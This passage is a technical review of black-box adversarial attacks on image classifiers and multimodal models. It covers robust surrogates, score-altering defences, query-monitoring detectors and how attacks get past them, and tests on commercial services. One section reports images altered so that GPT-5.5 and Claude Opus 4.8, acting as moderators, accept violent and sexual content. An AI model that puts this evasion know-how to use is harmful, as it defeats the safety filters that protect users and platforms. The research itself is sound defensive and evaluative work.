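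The improvement seems to come more from the surrogates than from the feedback. With two surrogates, BASES has only one weight to adjust. On the ResNet-18, a transfer attack from the robust WideResNet alone reached 14.40% without any feedback, more than BASES did. The close match on Swin-L is also partly due to shared architecture, since the Swin-B surrogate is a smaller model of the same design from the same research group. Sharing an architectural family is not enough by itself, because *TransferBench* found robust targets difficult even with surrogates from the same family.

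LGV accidentally tests whether the surrogate's robustness is what matters. It started from the same robust WideResNet as the other transfer attacks, but retraining at a high learning rate destroyed that robustness, and AutoAttack fooled the retrained versions on every image. LGV then performed as if it had a standard surrogate, with 81.34% success on the standard ResNet-50 and 1.57% on Swin-L. A similar attack that perturbed the WideResNet only slightly preserved most of the model's robustness and reached 8.16% on Swin-L. Attacks that retrain their surrogates during the search, such as LeBA, could also destroy their surrogates' robustness.

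Djilani and colleagues also measured gradient alignment between surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. Attacks that follow a surrogate's gradient, such as P-RGF and GFCS, should therefore also benefit from robust surrogates when the target is robust, though the experiments did not include them.

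Against the standard ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker who sees scores could probably avoid choosing the wrong kind of surrogate by sending just one image made with each kind and comparing how far each image lowers the margin loss.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reached a different result for standard targets. It prepared 36 architectures in both standard and robust versions, then generated adversarial examples on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones. The attack used no queries, and its perturbation budget was 16/255, four times that in *RobustBlack*. The table shows the targets' accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

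| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates were better than standard ones against both kinds of target, by a large margin for robust targets and a small one for standard targets. Awad and colleagues also conclude that robust models are especially vulnerable to each other, because accuracy was 13.16% for robust targets attacked with robust surrogates, far below the 32.88% for standard targets attacked with standard surrogates. That comparison is less secure because images that the target misclassified before any attack also lower accuracy, and robust models usually make more such errors. Comparing two surrogates on the same targets avoids this problem.

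The disagreement about standard targets may be due to the perturbation budget and how robust the surrogates were. A robust surrogate forces the attack to make broad changes to features that many models share, and a budget of 4/255 may be too small for these changes to work. Awad and colleagues also used a faster form of adversarial training, which updates the model and the adversarial perturbation from a single gradient computation. Their surrogates may have been only mildly robust, whereas *RobustBlack* deliberately focuses on extremely robust models. Settling the question would require varying the budget and the surrogate's robustness together, which neither experiment does.

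### Attacks beyond the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbations of one type and size. According to Zheng and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B in their transfer tests were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the same budget as the attacks in *RobustBlack*. The defence gradually weakened as Djilani and colleagues raised the attack budget while keeping the standard surrogates.

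| Attack and target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES, robust ResNet-50 | 2.83 | 5.09 | 13.76 |
| TREMBA, robust ResNet-50 | 3.56 | 9.52 | 32.67 |
| BASES, robust Swin-L | 1.26 | 2.18 | 4.79 |
| TREMBA, robust Swin-L | 1.25 | 4.02 | 16.41 |

Doubling the queries at 16/255 raised TREMBA's success rate on the ResNet-50 to about 38% and left BASES at 14%. Djilani and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' robustness does not collapse at larger budgets. The evidence is weaker than for 4/255, because they give no AutoAttack rates at 8/255 or 16/255. The highest achievable success rate must rise with the budget, so these attacks may be missing a growing number of vulnerable images. The paper also mentions a 79% success rate for Square Attack at 16/255 with twice the queries, apparently against the defended ResNet-50. That would mean the defence had largely failed, but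 the paper also gives 79.04% for the undefended network at 4/255, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on robust ImageNet models with much looser limits, allowing an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255) and up to 100,000 queries. Against two robust ResNet-based models, MCG had the highest success rate and needed the fewest queries of all the score-based attacks. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50. The success rates of most other attacks fell far more, while their query counts stayed similar.

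The target models were probably much easier to fool at that budget than those in *RobustBlack*, which would explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. One of the two targets was trained with a budget of 1/255, so the attacker could make changes nearly eight times as large as any used in its training. MCG's success rate is a lower bound on the share of images that have adversarial examples. If MCG succeeded on nearly every image without the defence, at least 85% of the images must have had targeted adversarial examples with the defence in place. On the least robust model in *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack found untargeted adversarial examples for only half of the images. The benchmark therefore shows that MCG searches well when adversarial examples exist, but it provides little evidence about models whose training matches the attack.

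Adversarial training with very small perturbations can also make a model look safer than it is. According to *RobustBlack*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues found that such training mainly hid useful gradients from the attacker. Their transfer attack overcame this by doubling its own perturbation budget, but training with larger perturbations did improve robustness.

### Training settings that help against only one attack

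Zimmer and Karame tested whether ordinary training settings offer some protection when a model's owner lacks the resources for adversarial training. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used a transfer attack with ten surrogates and Square Attack with 500 queries, but no combined attack. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
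|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Best combination of settings | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

A lower learning rate, which means smaller updates during training, protected against transfer but made Square Attack more successful. Zimmer and Karame explain the trade-off by how smooth the loss is. Low learning rates tend to produce models whose loss curves sharply as the image changes. Their gradients point in less predictable directions, so they align poorly with a surrogate's. But sharp curvature also means that a smaller change can be enough to fool the model. If the loss must rise by c, the gradient has length G and the largest curvature is σ, any successful change has a length of at least

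c/G − 2σc²/G³

With c = 1 and G = 2, raising σ from 0.4 to 1 lowers this bound from 0.40 to 0.25. An attacker who finds directions by querying can exploit this reduction without a surrogate.

A combined attack can exploit a model that is vulnerable to either transfer or queries. At the lowest learning rate, the model keeps 48% accuracy under transfer, but an attacker who switches to Square Attack can reduce it to 13%. Some of the protection against transfer may also be due to the experiment's setup, because the ten surrogates used the default settings. An attacker who guessed the learning rate could train surrogates to match.

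Searching over all the settings together gave modest protection against Square Attack. Adversarial training lost about the same amount of clean accuracy and protected much better against both attacks, but it took up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

### The cost in clean accuracy

ImageNet models pay a higher price in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues list these clean accuracies for standard models and their counterparts trained for 4/255:

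| Architecture | Standard | Robust | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 64.02% | 12.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.80% | 76.02% | 7.8 |
| Swin-B | 85.20% | 76.16% | 9.0 |

Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy further. A ResNet-50 trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.53%. The two newer architectures lose less than the ResNet-50, but the loss is still eight or nine percentage points, although Djilani and colleagues argue that very large models and extensive data augmentation now make strong robustness possible without losing clean accuracy.

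These accuracies and the success rates in *RobustBlack* can be combined to estimate roughly when the robust model is the better choice. Without an attack, the standard ResNet-50 classifies 76 of 100 photographs correctly and the robust one 64. If Square Attack alters all 100, the standard model classifies about 16 correctly and the robust one about 54. If all errors count equally, the robust model is therefore better only when attackers alter more than about a quarter of the images it receives. The threshold is lower where errors caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones, as in a filter for forbidden images.

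## Experiments against defences that alter scores or monitor queries

Adversarial training changes the model, which lowers its accuracy and takes extra computation. A service whose model is already trained can instead disrupt the attacker's search by altering the scores it returns or monitoring for suspicious series of queries. These defences leave the model's parameters unchanged, so nearly all of its adversarial images still exist and are only harder to find.

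### Random noise on the input

The defence of Qin and colleagues adds fresh noise to every image before the model classifies it:

returned scores = model(x + νv)

Here v contains one random number per pixel value, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ν sets the size of the noise. With ν = 0.02, a typical pixel value moves by about 5 steps on the scale of 255. An attacker who tries a step μu wants to know f(x + μu) − f(x), the change in loss, but now sees

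f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

with different noise in each query. If the true change is small, the noise decides whether it looks like a gain or a loss.

In the cat example from the first section, change A lowered the margin loss from 0.30 to 0.24. Suppose the noise shifts the two answers as follows:

| Image sent | True margin loss | Shift from noise | Margin loss returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
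| Original with change A | 0.24 | +0.05 | 0.29 |

The loss seems to have risen by 0.02, so the attacker discards A, a useful change. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the attacker misjudges A 20% of the time. The error rate rises to 44% for a change that lowers the loss by only 0.01 and falls to 0.2% for one that lowers it by 0.20.

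Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of such an error is at most

2Lν√D / |h|

where h is the true change in loss, L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change, and D is the number of pixel values. They conclude that the noise works best when it is large compared with the attacker's own steps. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's errors, and this is an upper bound. It is also very loose. A step of length η changes the loss by at most Lη, so for a 224-by-224 image and ν = 0.02 the bound exceeds 100% for every step shorter than about 15.5. That is longer than the whole of the usual L2 budget.

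Qin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05, except for SimBA, which had an L2 budget of 5. They tuned each attack separately for each defence and reported its best result.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with noise (ν = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 75.5% |
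| SignHunter | 97% | 68.6% |
| Bandits | 98% | 46.4% |
| SimBA | 71.9% | 38.8% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 89.9% |

The defence weakened Square Attack the least, probably because the attack's patches change the loss by more than the noise does. The defence also lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%.

More noise protects better but causes more errors on ordinary images. Fine-tuning the model on noisy images reduces these errors. With ν = 0.05 and a fine-tuned model, NES succeeded on 57.9% of images and Square Attack on 85.4%, while clean accuracy was 71.2%. Noise also adds to the protection from adversarial training. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 84.1% to 61.4% and clean accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

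### Rewriting the scores but keeping the label

A service can avoid the loss of accuracy by altering the scores after the model has chosen a label. AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), from 2022, does this so that progress looks like failure. Fu and colleagues give its formula in terms of the margin loss L, measured here in logits, the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. The simpler version, AAA-linear, cuts the range of L into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one:

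returned loss = (2⌊L/τ⌋ + 1)τ − L

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 6, a true loss of 5 becomes 1 and a true loss of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who has just lowered the true loss from 5 to 4 sees the returned loss double and undoes the change. The returned loss stays positive as long as the model is right, so the label never changes.

A second version, AAA-sine, adds a wave to the true loss. Its formula simplifies to

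returned loss = L + ατ · sin(2πL/τ)

With the default α = 0.7, the slope is reversed over about 43% of each interval and correct over the rest.

Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which Fu and colleagues published in February 2026, breaks the curve into short pieces. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains L, and r = L − b. DLD returns one of two values:

high = b + hτ + (1 − h)r

low = b + hτ − hr

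Which one depends on r. Narrow stripes of "high" and "low" alternate across the interval, each 2% of its length in the main experiments. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker who steadily improves an image would see this:

| True loss | Stripe | Returned loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | low | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | high | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | low | 0.38 |

An attacker who holds the first image rejects both better ones. Any further improvement within the interval also returns a loss above 0.30, so the search is stuck unless a single step reaches the next interval or fools the model.

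Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a variant that chooses "high" at random with probability p. If no step can change the true loss by more than ε, and the loss starts at τ or above, an ordinary keep-or-discard attack succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6 and p = 0.5, this is about 3% for ε = 1 and 25% for ε = 2. When ε exceeds 3, the exponent is zero and the guarantee disappears. It therefore protects against many small steps, not against a few large ones.

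### Random scaling and gradient confusion

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by one random number m, drawn afresh for each query. Random Logit Scaling (RLS) keeps the order of the classes because m is positive, but it changes the ratio between any two probabilities:

new ratio = (old ratio)^m

Suppose m is 0.5 for the original cat photograph and 3 for the photograph with change A. The margins returned to the attacker are about 0.14 and 0.69, so the model seems to have become far more certain, although the true margin fell.

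Dashtbani and colleagues draw m from one of two ranges, 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. In the wider range, 99% of draws exceed 10, which makes a class that was twice as likely as its rival appear over 1,000 times as likely. For most queries, this is close to returning only the label, so part of the protection comes from giving the attacker less information.

Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) uses no randomness. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, take advantage of the fact that a model's owner can compute its gradient exactly. For each query, GCD looks for altered probabilities ỹ that solve

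minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

where ŷ holds the true probabilities, f is the true loss and f̃ is the loss that the attacker would compute from ỹ. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is most negative when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The limit ξ, set at 0.5, restricts the total change in the probabilities. GCD solves an approximation of this problem, altering only 20 of the 1,000 scores on ImageNet, and then restores the original top class if it has changed. This adds about 15% to the time per query.

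The gradients were far from opposite in a test on ten ImageNet images, where the angle between them ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees, with many values near 50. Javeri and colleagues prove that an attacker taking very short steps in random directions misjudges at least θ/180 of them, where θ is the angle in degrees, which gives 28% at 50 degrees. The guarantee weakens as the steps get longer, and it doesn't apply to a surrogate's gradient, which is not a random direction. An angle of 50 degrees should slow a search more than stop it, since a small step along the misleading gradient still makes 64% of the possible progress. The measured success rates fell further than this suggests, so the altered scores probably mislead attacks in other ways too.

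### How far success rates fell

All the papers use an untargeted Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, but their target models and query limits differ.

| Defence | Target model | Query limit | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | WRN-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 47.6% |
| AAA-linear | WRN-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 26.6% |
| DLD | WRN-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
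| RLS, m up to 10 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.6% |
| RLS, m up to 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 48.5% |
| GCD | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |

DLD is no better than AAA-linear here because Fu and colleagues designed it for attackers who know about the defence, and the table shows results for the ordinary attack. On MaxViT-T, a newer network that was already more resistant to Square Attack, DLD reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 9.0%.

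The success rates of other attacks often fell further. On the ResNet-50, RLS with the narrower range cut SignHunter's success rate from 100% to 24.5%, Bandits' from 99.6% to 54.2% and NES's from 99.3% to 57.8%. Javeri and colleagues also tested GCD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where SignHunter's rate fell from 99.0% to 14.5% and Square Attack's from 99.4% to 30.7%. They describe GCD as lowering success rates consistently, but it was not always the best defence. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack's success rate was 26.7% against AAA-sine and 33.8% against GCD, and SignHunter's was 15.1% against AAA-sine and 21.4% against GCD.

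Rankings that combine results from different papers are unreliable, as the results for random noise show. With ν = 0.02 and the same perturbation budget, Square Attack succeeded on 89.9% of ImageNet images in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, but on 75.5% in those of Dashtbani and colleagues, who used the same architecture and query limit. The tuning of the attack probably explains much of this difference. Fu and colleagues found that the defended WRN-50 still classified 53.3% of images correctly after 2,500 queries, so at most 46.7% of the attacks had succeeded. The different model and lower query limit may explain this lower success rate.

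The four label-preserving defences reduce accuracy little or not at all, but they can make the scores less reliable, which affects users such as doctors or fraud departments who act on the confidence as well as the label. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It was 2.7% without a defence, 4.0% with the narrower RLS and 4.5% with the wider one. AAA-sine lowered it to 2.2% because AAA also corrects the model's confidence while it rewrites the scores. GCD distorts the scores most, with changes to the probabilities that summed to 0.58 on average on ImageNet, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA. That is above GCD's own limit of 0.5, perhaps because it rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

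Adaptive attacks have overcome several defences of both kinds, those that alter scores and those that monitor queries.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Query monitoring leaves the scores alone and looks for the attack itself. A score-based attack sends many versions of one image, whereas ordinary users mostly send unrelated ones. Qin and colleagues describe detectors that store past queries and compare each new one with them. A simple rule of this kind would be

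alarm if the mean distance from x to its k nearest stored queries is below t

Queries from the same attack are much closer together than unrelated photographs. With the usual L2 budget of 12.3 for a 224-by-224 image, two such queries are at most 24.6 apart, while two unrelated photographs that differ by 0.3 per pixel value are about 116 apart. A practical detector would probably compare compact summaries of the images, because storing and comparing full images takes a lot of memory and computation.

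A detector that keeps a separate history for each account relies on each attacker using one account, or on new accounts being costly to open. A shared history avoids this assumption but needs far more storage and many more comparisons. Either kind must also keep queries for long enough, and Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker who waits between queries forces the defender to store a very long history. The detector must also tolerate innocent near-duplicates, such as frames from a video or several crops of one photograph. Loosening the threshold to avoid blocking these users would give attackers more queries before detection.

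Fu and colleagues note that detection effectively limits the number of queries, which pushes attackers towards methods that need few. Combined attacks are among these methods.

### The missing combined attacks

None of the four papers that introduced or tested these score-altering defences reports results for a combined attack. Qin and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that use surrogates, because these usually assume a surrogate trained on the target model's own data, which is hard to obtain in practice. Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack, which they cite BlackboxBench as identifying as the strongest score-based attack, but Zheng and colleagues rank the combined attack MCG above it. Dashtbani and colleagues used BlackboxBench's implementations of five query-only attacks but none of its combined attacks. Javeri and colleagues tested four query-only attacks.

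BlackboxBench comes closer to the missing comparison because it tests score-based attacks against input noise and both versions of AAA. These experiments use the same targeted attacks as its tests on adversarially trained models, with up to 100,000 queries. That limit is suited to testing whether an attacker eventually succeeds, but for combined attacks, results within the first ten queries matter more.

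The mechanisms suggest an answer, and it differs between attacks. Take input noise with ν = 0.02 and assume a linear loss. The noise then shifts the difference between two answers by a typical 0.028 times the length of the gradient, while a step shifts it by its own length times its alignment times the length of the gradient. The chance of misjudging a step follows from the ratio of the two:

| Step | Length | Assumed alignment | Chance of misjudging it |
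|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, random probe | 0.05 | 0.002 | 50% |
| P-RGF, probe along the surrogate's gradient | 0.05 | 0.1 | 43% |
| GFCS, random mixture | 2 | 0.01 | 24% |
| GFCS, surrogate's gradient | 2 | 0.1 | under one in a billion |

By this estimate, noise would severely impair P-RGF, which measures slopes with tiny probes, but would hardly affect GFCS as long as the surrogate's gradient is useful. Real losses are curved, so the last figure is far too favourable to the attacker, but noise should still harm short probes more than long steps.

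Taking long steps does not overcome defences that rewrite scores. Under AAA-linear with τ = 6, a GFCS step that lowers the true loss from 5 to 3 appears to raise it from 1 to 3. GFCS would discard the step and might accept its opposite. DLD could also trap GFCS, as it could any search that keeps or discards each step. Even an attack that normally takes four to six queries uses the scores to choose its steps, so these defences may well stop it.

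These defences cannot stop an image that already fools the model. Because AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD all aim to return the label the model would have chosen anyway, a transferred image succeeds as often with them as without them. At an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the first image from MCG's generator fooled an undefended WRN-50 more than half the time. DLD held Square Attack to a 27.7% success rate on a WRN-50 at the same budget. The figures are not directly comparable, because the MCG test used photographs from only ten classes and the two networks may have had different weights. They do suggest that an attacker with a good surrogate could reach success rates well above the defended ones in the table.

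Input noise can change the predicted label, so it might restore the correct label for a few adversarial images that only just fool the model. At ν = 0.02, the noise changed the WRN-50's prediction on only 4.2% of the correctly classified photographs, and the prediction for a transferred image that lies well inside the wrong class should be about as stable.

Published results offer some indirect support. When a defence misleads the search, the attacks that still succeed tend to need few queries. Square Attack's mean query count over successful attacks fell from 74 to 14 on ImageNet with the wider RLS, and from 112 to 11 on CIFAR-10 with GCD. In another test of the wider RLS, the success rate was 44.5% at limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% at 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues see this as evidence that the defence does more than delay attacks. It also means that almost all the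 successes came within the first 1,000 queries, before the false scores could do much harm.

Dashtbani and colleagues also doubled the L-infinity budget to 0.1. Square Attack then needed only 20 queries on average against the undefended ResNet-50, and it still succeeded on 87% to 94% of images under RLS. The larger budget also makes adversarial images more common, so this result only suggests that attacks needing fewer queries withstand RLS better. A low query count is also not enough by itself for an attack to succeed under RLS. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Bandits needed 62 queries on average without a defence, yet its success rate fell from 100% to 0.5% under the wider RLS. Bandits relies on small differences between scores, which the random scaling destroys.

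The number of queries matters more directly for query monitoring. A detector that compares images cannot recognise an attack from a single query, because it has no earlier query to compare it with. Suppose the detector blocks an attacker after ten similar queries. Going by its median query counts with one surrogate, GFCS would by then have succeeded on more than half the images against ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but on fewer than half against Inception-v3. The detector would also stop most targeted attacks that use a single surrogate, but few targeted attacks by BASES, which uses 20.

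## Evidence from deployed systems

In laboratory studies, the attacker can usually see every class score and send up to 10,000 images. Commercial vision services return less information, charge for each query, and run on models whose training data outsiders don't know. Researchers have attacked some of these services directly, often with 100 images or fewer.

### How many scores the attacker sees

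According to Suya and colleagues, most prediction services return scores for only a few top labels. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of labels, but Cai and colleagues found that it usually returned only the ten most likely. Clarifai, another provider, returned at most 200. Services with few classes are more likely to return every score. An attacker might also get full scores from a model running on their own hardware inside a secure enclave, which hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. But a face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match", and a malware author may be unable to query the victim's detector before the attack.

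Untargeted attacks lose little when a service returns only the top scores. Suya and colleagues point out that most of them need only the score of the true class, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. In the cat example from the first section, an attacker who saw only the top label and its score would get "cat 0.60", "cat 0.55", "cat 0.57" and "fox 0.42", and could still keep change A, discard change B and stop at change C. GFCS also needs the second-highest score, so two scores are enough for an untargeted attack.

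A targeted attack is harder because the list may not include the target class's score. If the target is "dog", none of those four answers shows whether "dog" became more likely. Existing attacks avoid this problem by starting from a photograph of a dog and moving it step by step towards the cat photograph, while keeping "dog" among the visible labels. The attack succeeds if the remaining difference from the cat photograph fits within the perturbation budget.

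Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in this way and tested it with only the top label and its score visible, a limit of 100,000 queries and no surrogate. Its success rate passed 30%, and it clearly beat the older NES version as the number of queries grew. But the label-only attack SignFlip did better at most query counts, so researchers have not yet found a good way to use the extra score. Only one of the 164 attacks in the survey was explicitly designed for top-k scores.

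The gap between labels and full scores is much larger. For targeted attacks without surrogates, Suya and colleagues report about 20% success with labels and nearly 100% with full scores at 10,000 queries. A combined attack can lose much less when it sees only labels, because it gets its candidate images from the surrogates. When Cai and colleagues replayed saved BASES images using only labels, the attack failed often on just one network, a vision transformer, where the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% after the others.

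### Prices, rate limits and preprocessing

Google Cloud currently allows 1,800 label-detection requests per minute. It charges per image after the first 1,000 requests each month, which are free. An older worked example from O'Reilly used a price of $1.50 per 1,000 paid requests. The table applies this limit and price to the median query counts that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 for one targeted attack on Inception-v3. It excludes the free requests and any volume discount.

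| What the attacker saw | Median queries | Shortest time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $17 |
| The top label and its score | 49,624 | 28 minutes | $74 |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $4,050 |

Neither the price nor the rate limit would stop a determined attacker who can see scores and wants to alter one image. Both matter more to an attacker who has thousands of images or sees only labels. A combined attack that needs three queries per image could process over 300 images a month for free. The price also affects the evidence, since Huang and Zhang limited their test on Google's service to 500 queries per image to save money.

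These times are for an attacker who sends queries as fast as the limit allows. NES can come close because the probes for one gradient estimate are independent and can be sent in parallel. SimBA and GFCS have to wait for each answer before choosing the next image. If each answer takes half a second, 10,000 queries take them 83 minutes.

The service may also resize, crop or compress an image before the model classifies it. For example, if it halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, the typical change shrinks by half when the attacker moves each pixel value up or down at random, while a change that is the same across the block keeps its full size. An attacker who uses only surrogates cannot detect this, but query feedback reflects it because the scores describe the preprocessed image. This gives combined attacks an advantage over pure transfer that most laboratory tests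 don't measure. Adapting to the preprocessing takes queries, however, and mild JPEG compression more than tripled P-RGF's mean query count in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Not knowing the target model's training data is a problem mainly for the surrogate. According to Suya and colleagues, the setting closest to attacking a commercial service is one where the attacker's data and the target's training data have no images or labels in common. But the labels don't have to match in an untargeted attack. The attacker can use the surrogates to push the image away from its ImageNet class and monitor whatever label the service uses for the same object.

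### Attacks on commercial image services

Cai and colleagues used BASES to attack Google Cloud Vision in 2022, testing it on 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly. With 20 surrogates and an L-infinity budget of 12/255, BASES changed the top label on 91% of them and needed 2.9 queries on average. Huang and Zhang had reported eight queries for TREMBA in a similar test. BASES was more reliable on three undefended laboratory networks, where it succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with about 1.2 queries, although with a looser budget of 16/255. Because the Google test used only 100 images, its 91% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

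An attack counted as successful if any other label came out on top, which is a generous criterion because Google's labels overlap. For example, if the service scores a photograph "dog 0.96" and "mammal 0.95", a change that lowers the first score by 0.02 would count as a success, even though both labels are still in the list and both are correct. Anyone who relies on the labels would need to know how many of the 91 successes were of this kind.

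*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), which introduced CG-Attack, reports a stricter test on Imagga, a tagging service with over 3,000 labels. The attacker had to remove all three original top labels from the list within 500 queries. The table shows some of the attacks tested.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Median queries |
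|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | Yes | 85% | 21 |
| SimBA | No | 70% | 96 |
| TREMBA | Yes | 65% | 51 |
| Subspace Attack | Yes | 55% | 215 |
| SignHunter | No | 50% | 71 |
| P-RGF | Yes | 45% | 128 |
| NES | No | 30% | 361 |

The test used only 20 photographs, and CG-Attack beat SimBA by three, which could easily be chance. SimBA's five-image lead over P-RGF isn't statistically significant either. The table therefore can't show whether surrogates help on an unfamiliar service, but it gives no sign that they help every attack that uses them.

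These rates are well below the laboratory results in the same paper, where P-RGF succeeded on at least 94% of images against each of four ImageNet classifiers. Much of the difference comes from the query limit, which was 10,000 in the laboratory. P-RGF's median there was between 172 and 284 queries, so many of its successful attacks would have failed under a limit of 500.

Yin and colleagues attacked Imagga again in 2023, using 100 photographs and the same limit and criterion. Adding their generator, MCG, lowered the median query count to one for every attack method they tested. Most successful attacks therefore ended before any score could guide the search. BASES used fewer than three queries per image, which also left little opportunity to use Google's scores, so the successes on commercial services are mainly evidence for transfer.

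All three tests used ImageNet photographs, or images much like them, and surrogates trained on ImageNet. The surrogates' training data therefore closely matched the test images, even though the services' training data were unknown.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested pure transfer attacks on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, which had similar accuracy on unaltered images but differed in how well they resisted attacks. Alibaba's platform resisted untargeted attacks well and targeted ones badly, and Baidu's did the reverse. Targeted examples did transfer to these platforms, contrary to an earlier finding that they almost never do. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), a new transfer attack using Inception-v3 as the surrogate beat its rivals on Baidu's service by at least five percentage points, but the test used only 60 images, so five points amounts to three images.

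*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, concludes from direct tests that attacks are less effective on cloud services than research papers suggest. Laboratory studies had reported over 95% success within 1,000 queries, and the paper attributes the gap to several common mistakes that make attacks look more efficient than they are. The Imagga results for most of the older attacks fit this conclusion, but the BASES result on Google's service fits it less well, unless the loose success criterion explains the difference.

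### Multimodal models

Many services now use multimodal models, which take an image and a text prompt and usually answer in text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked commercial multimodal models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, by transfer alone. Its method, O-Attack, alters an image so that the model describes a different scene chosen by the attacker. It uses three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a network that places images and captions in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together, and the attack moves the altered image towards the target scene and its captions in that space.

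With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.4% on six commercial models and 77.1% on a larger group of ten. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget, the six-model average fell to 47.7%, and the rate on Kimi K2.5 fell from 79.7% to 25%.

These figures are not comparable with success rates on ImageNet classifiers. A multimodal model that writes captions has no fixed list of classes, so it has no margin loss. Nie and colleagues instead had a language model compare the caption of the altered image with the caption of the target scene, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as success. A caption can pass this threshold while getting part of the target scene wrong. But the attacker has to make the model describe a particular scene, which is harder than causing any wrong answer.

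The design of the attack mattered a lot here. M-Attack, an older method, used the same three surrogates and the same budget but averaged 36.2% on the ten models, less than half of O-Attack's rate. In *TransferBench*, by contrast, most of the apparent progress between attacks came from the choice of surrogates. Methods for attacking multimodal models are newer, so they may have had more room for improvement.

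In another experiment, O-Attack altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images so that a model acting as a moderator would accept them. The share of unsafe images detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Assuming the images that each model missed at first still passed after the attack, it worked on about 88% of those GPT-5.5 had caught and 98% of those Claude Opus 4.8 had caught. People have a more obvious motive to get unsafe images past a moderator than to make a model mislabel a photograph of a dog.

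O-Attack sends no queries while it constructs the image, so its results don't measure the value of feedback. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng et al., 2026) tested attacks that use feedback on Jev, a commercial typed decision model, which returns a structured answer such as a probability or a choice between options instead of free text. The attacker had no surrogate and no perturbation budget, and could visibly change the image by adding misleading text, drawing arrows or boxes, or rotating it, as long as the correct answer stayed the same. An attack succeeded if Jev's answer changed from correct to wrong.

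| Method | Mean success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed manipulations, no search | 36.1% | – |
| Search without score feedback | 38.6% | 13.6 |
| Search with score feedback | 50.8% | 7.2 |

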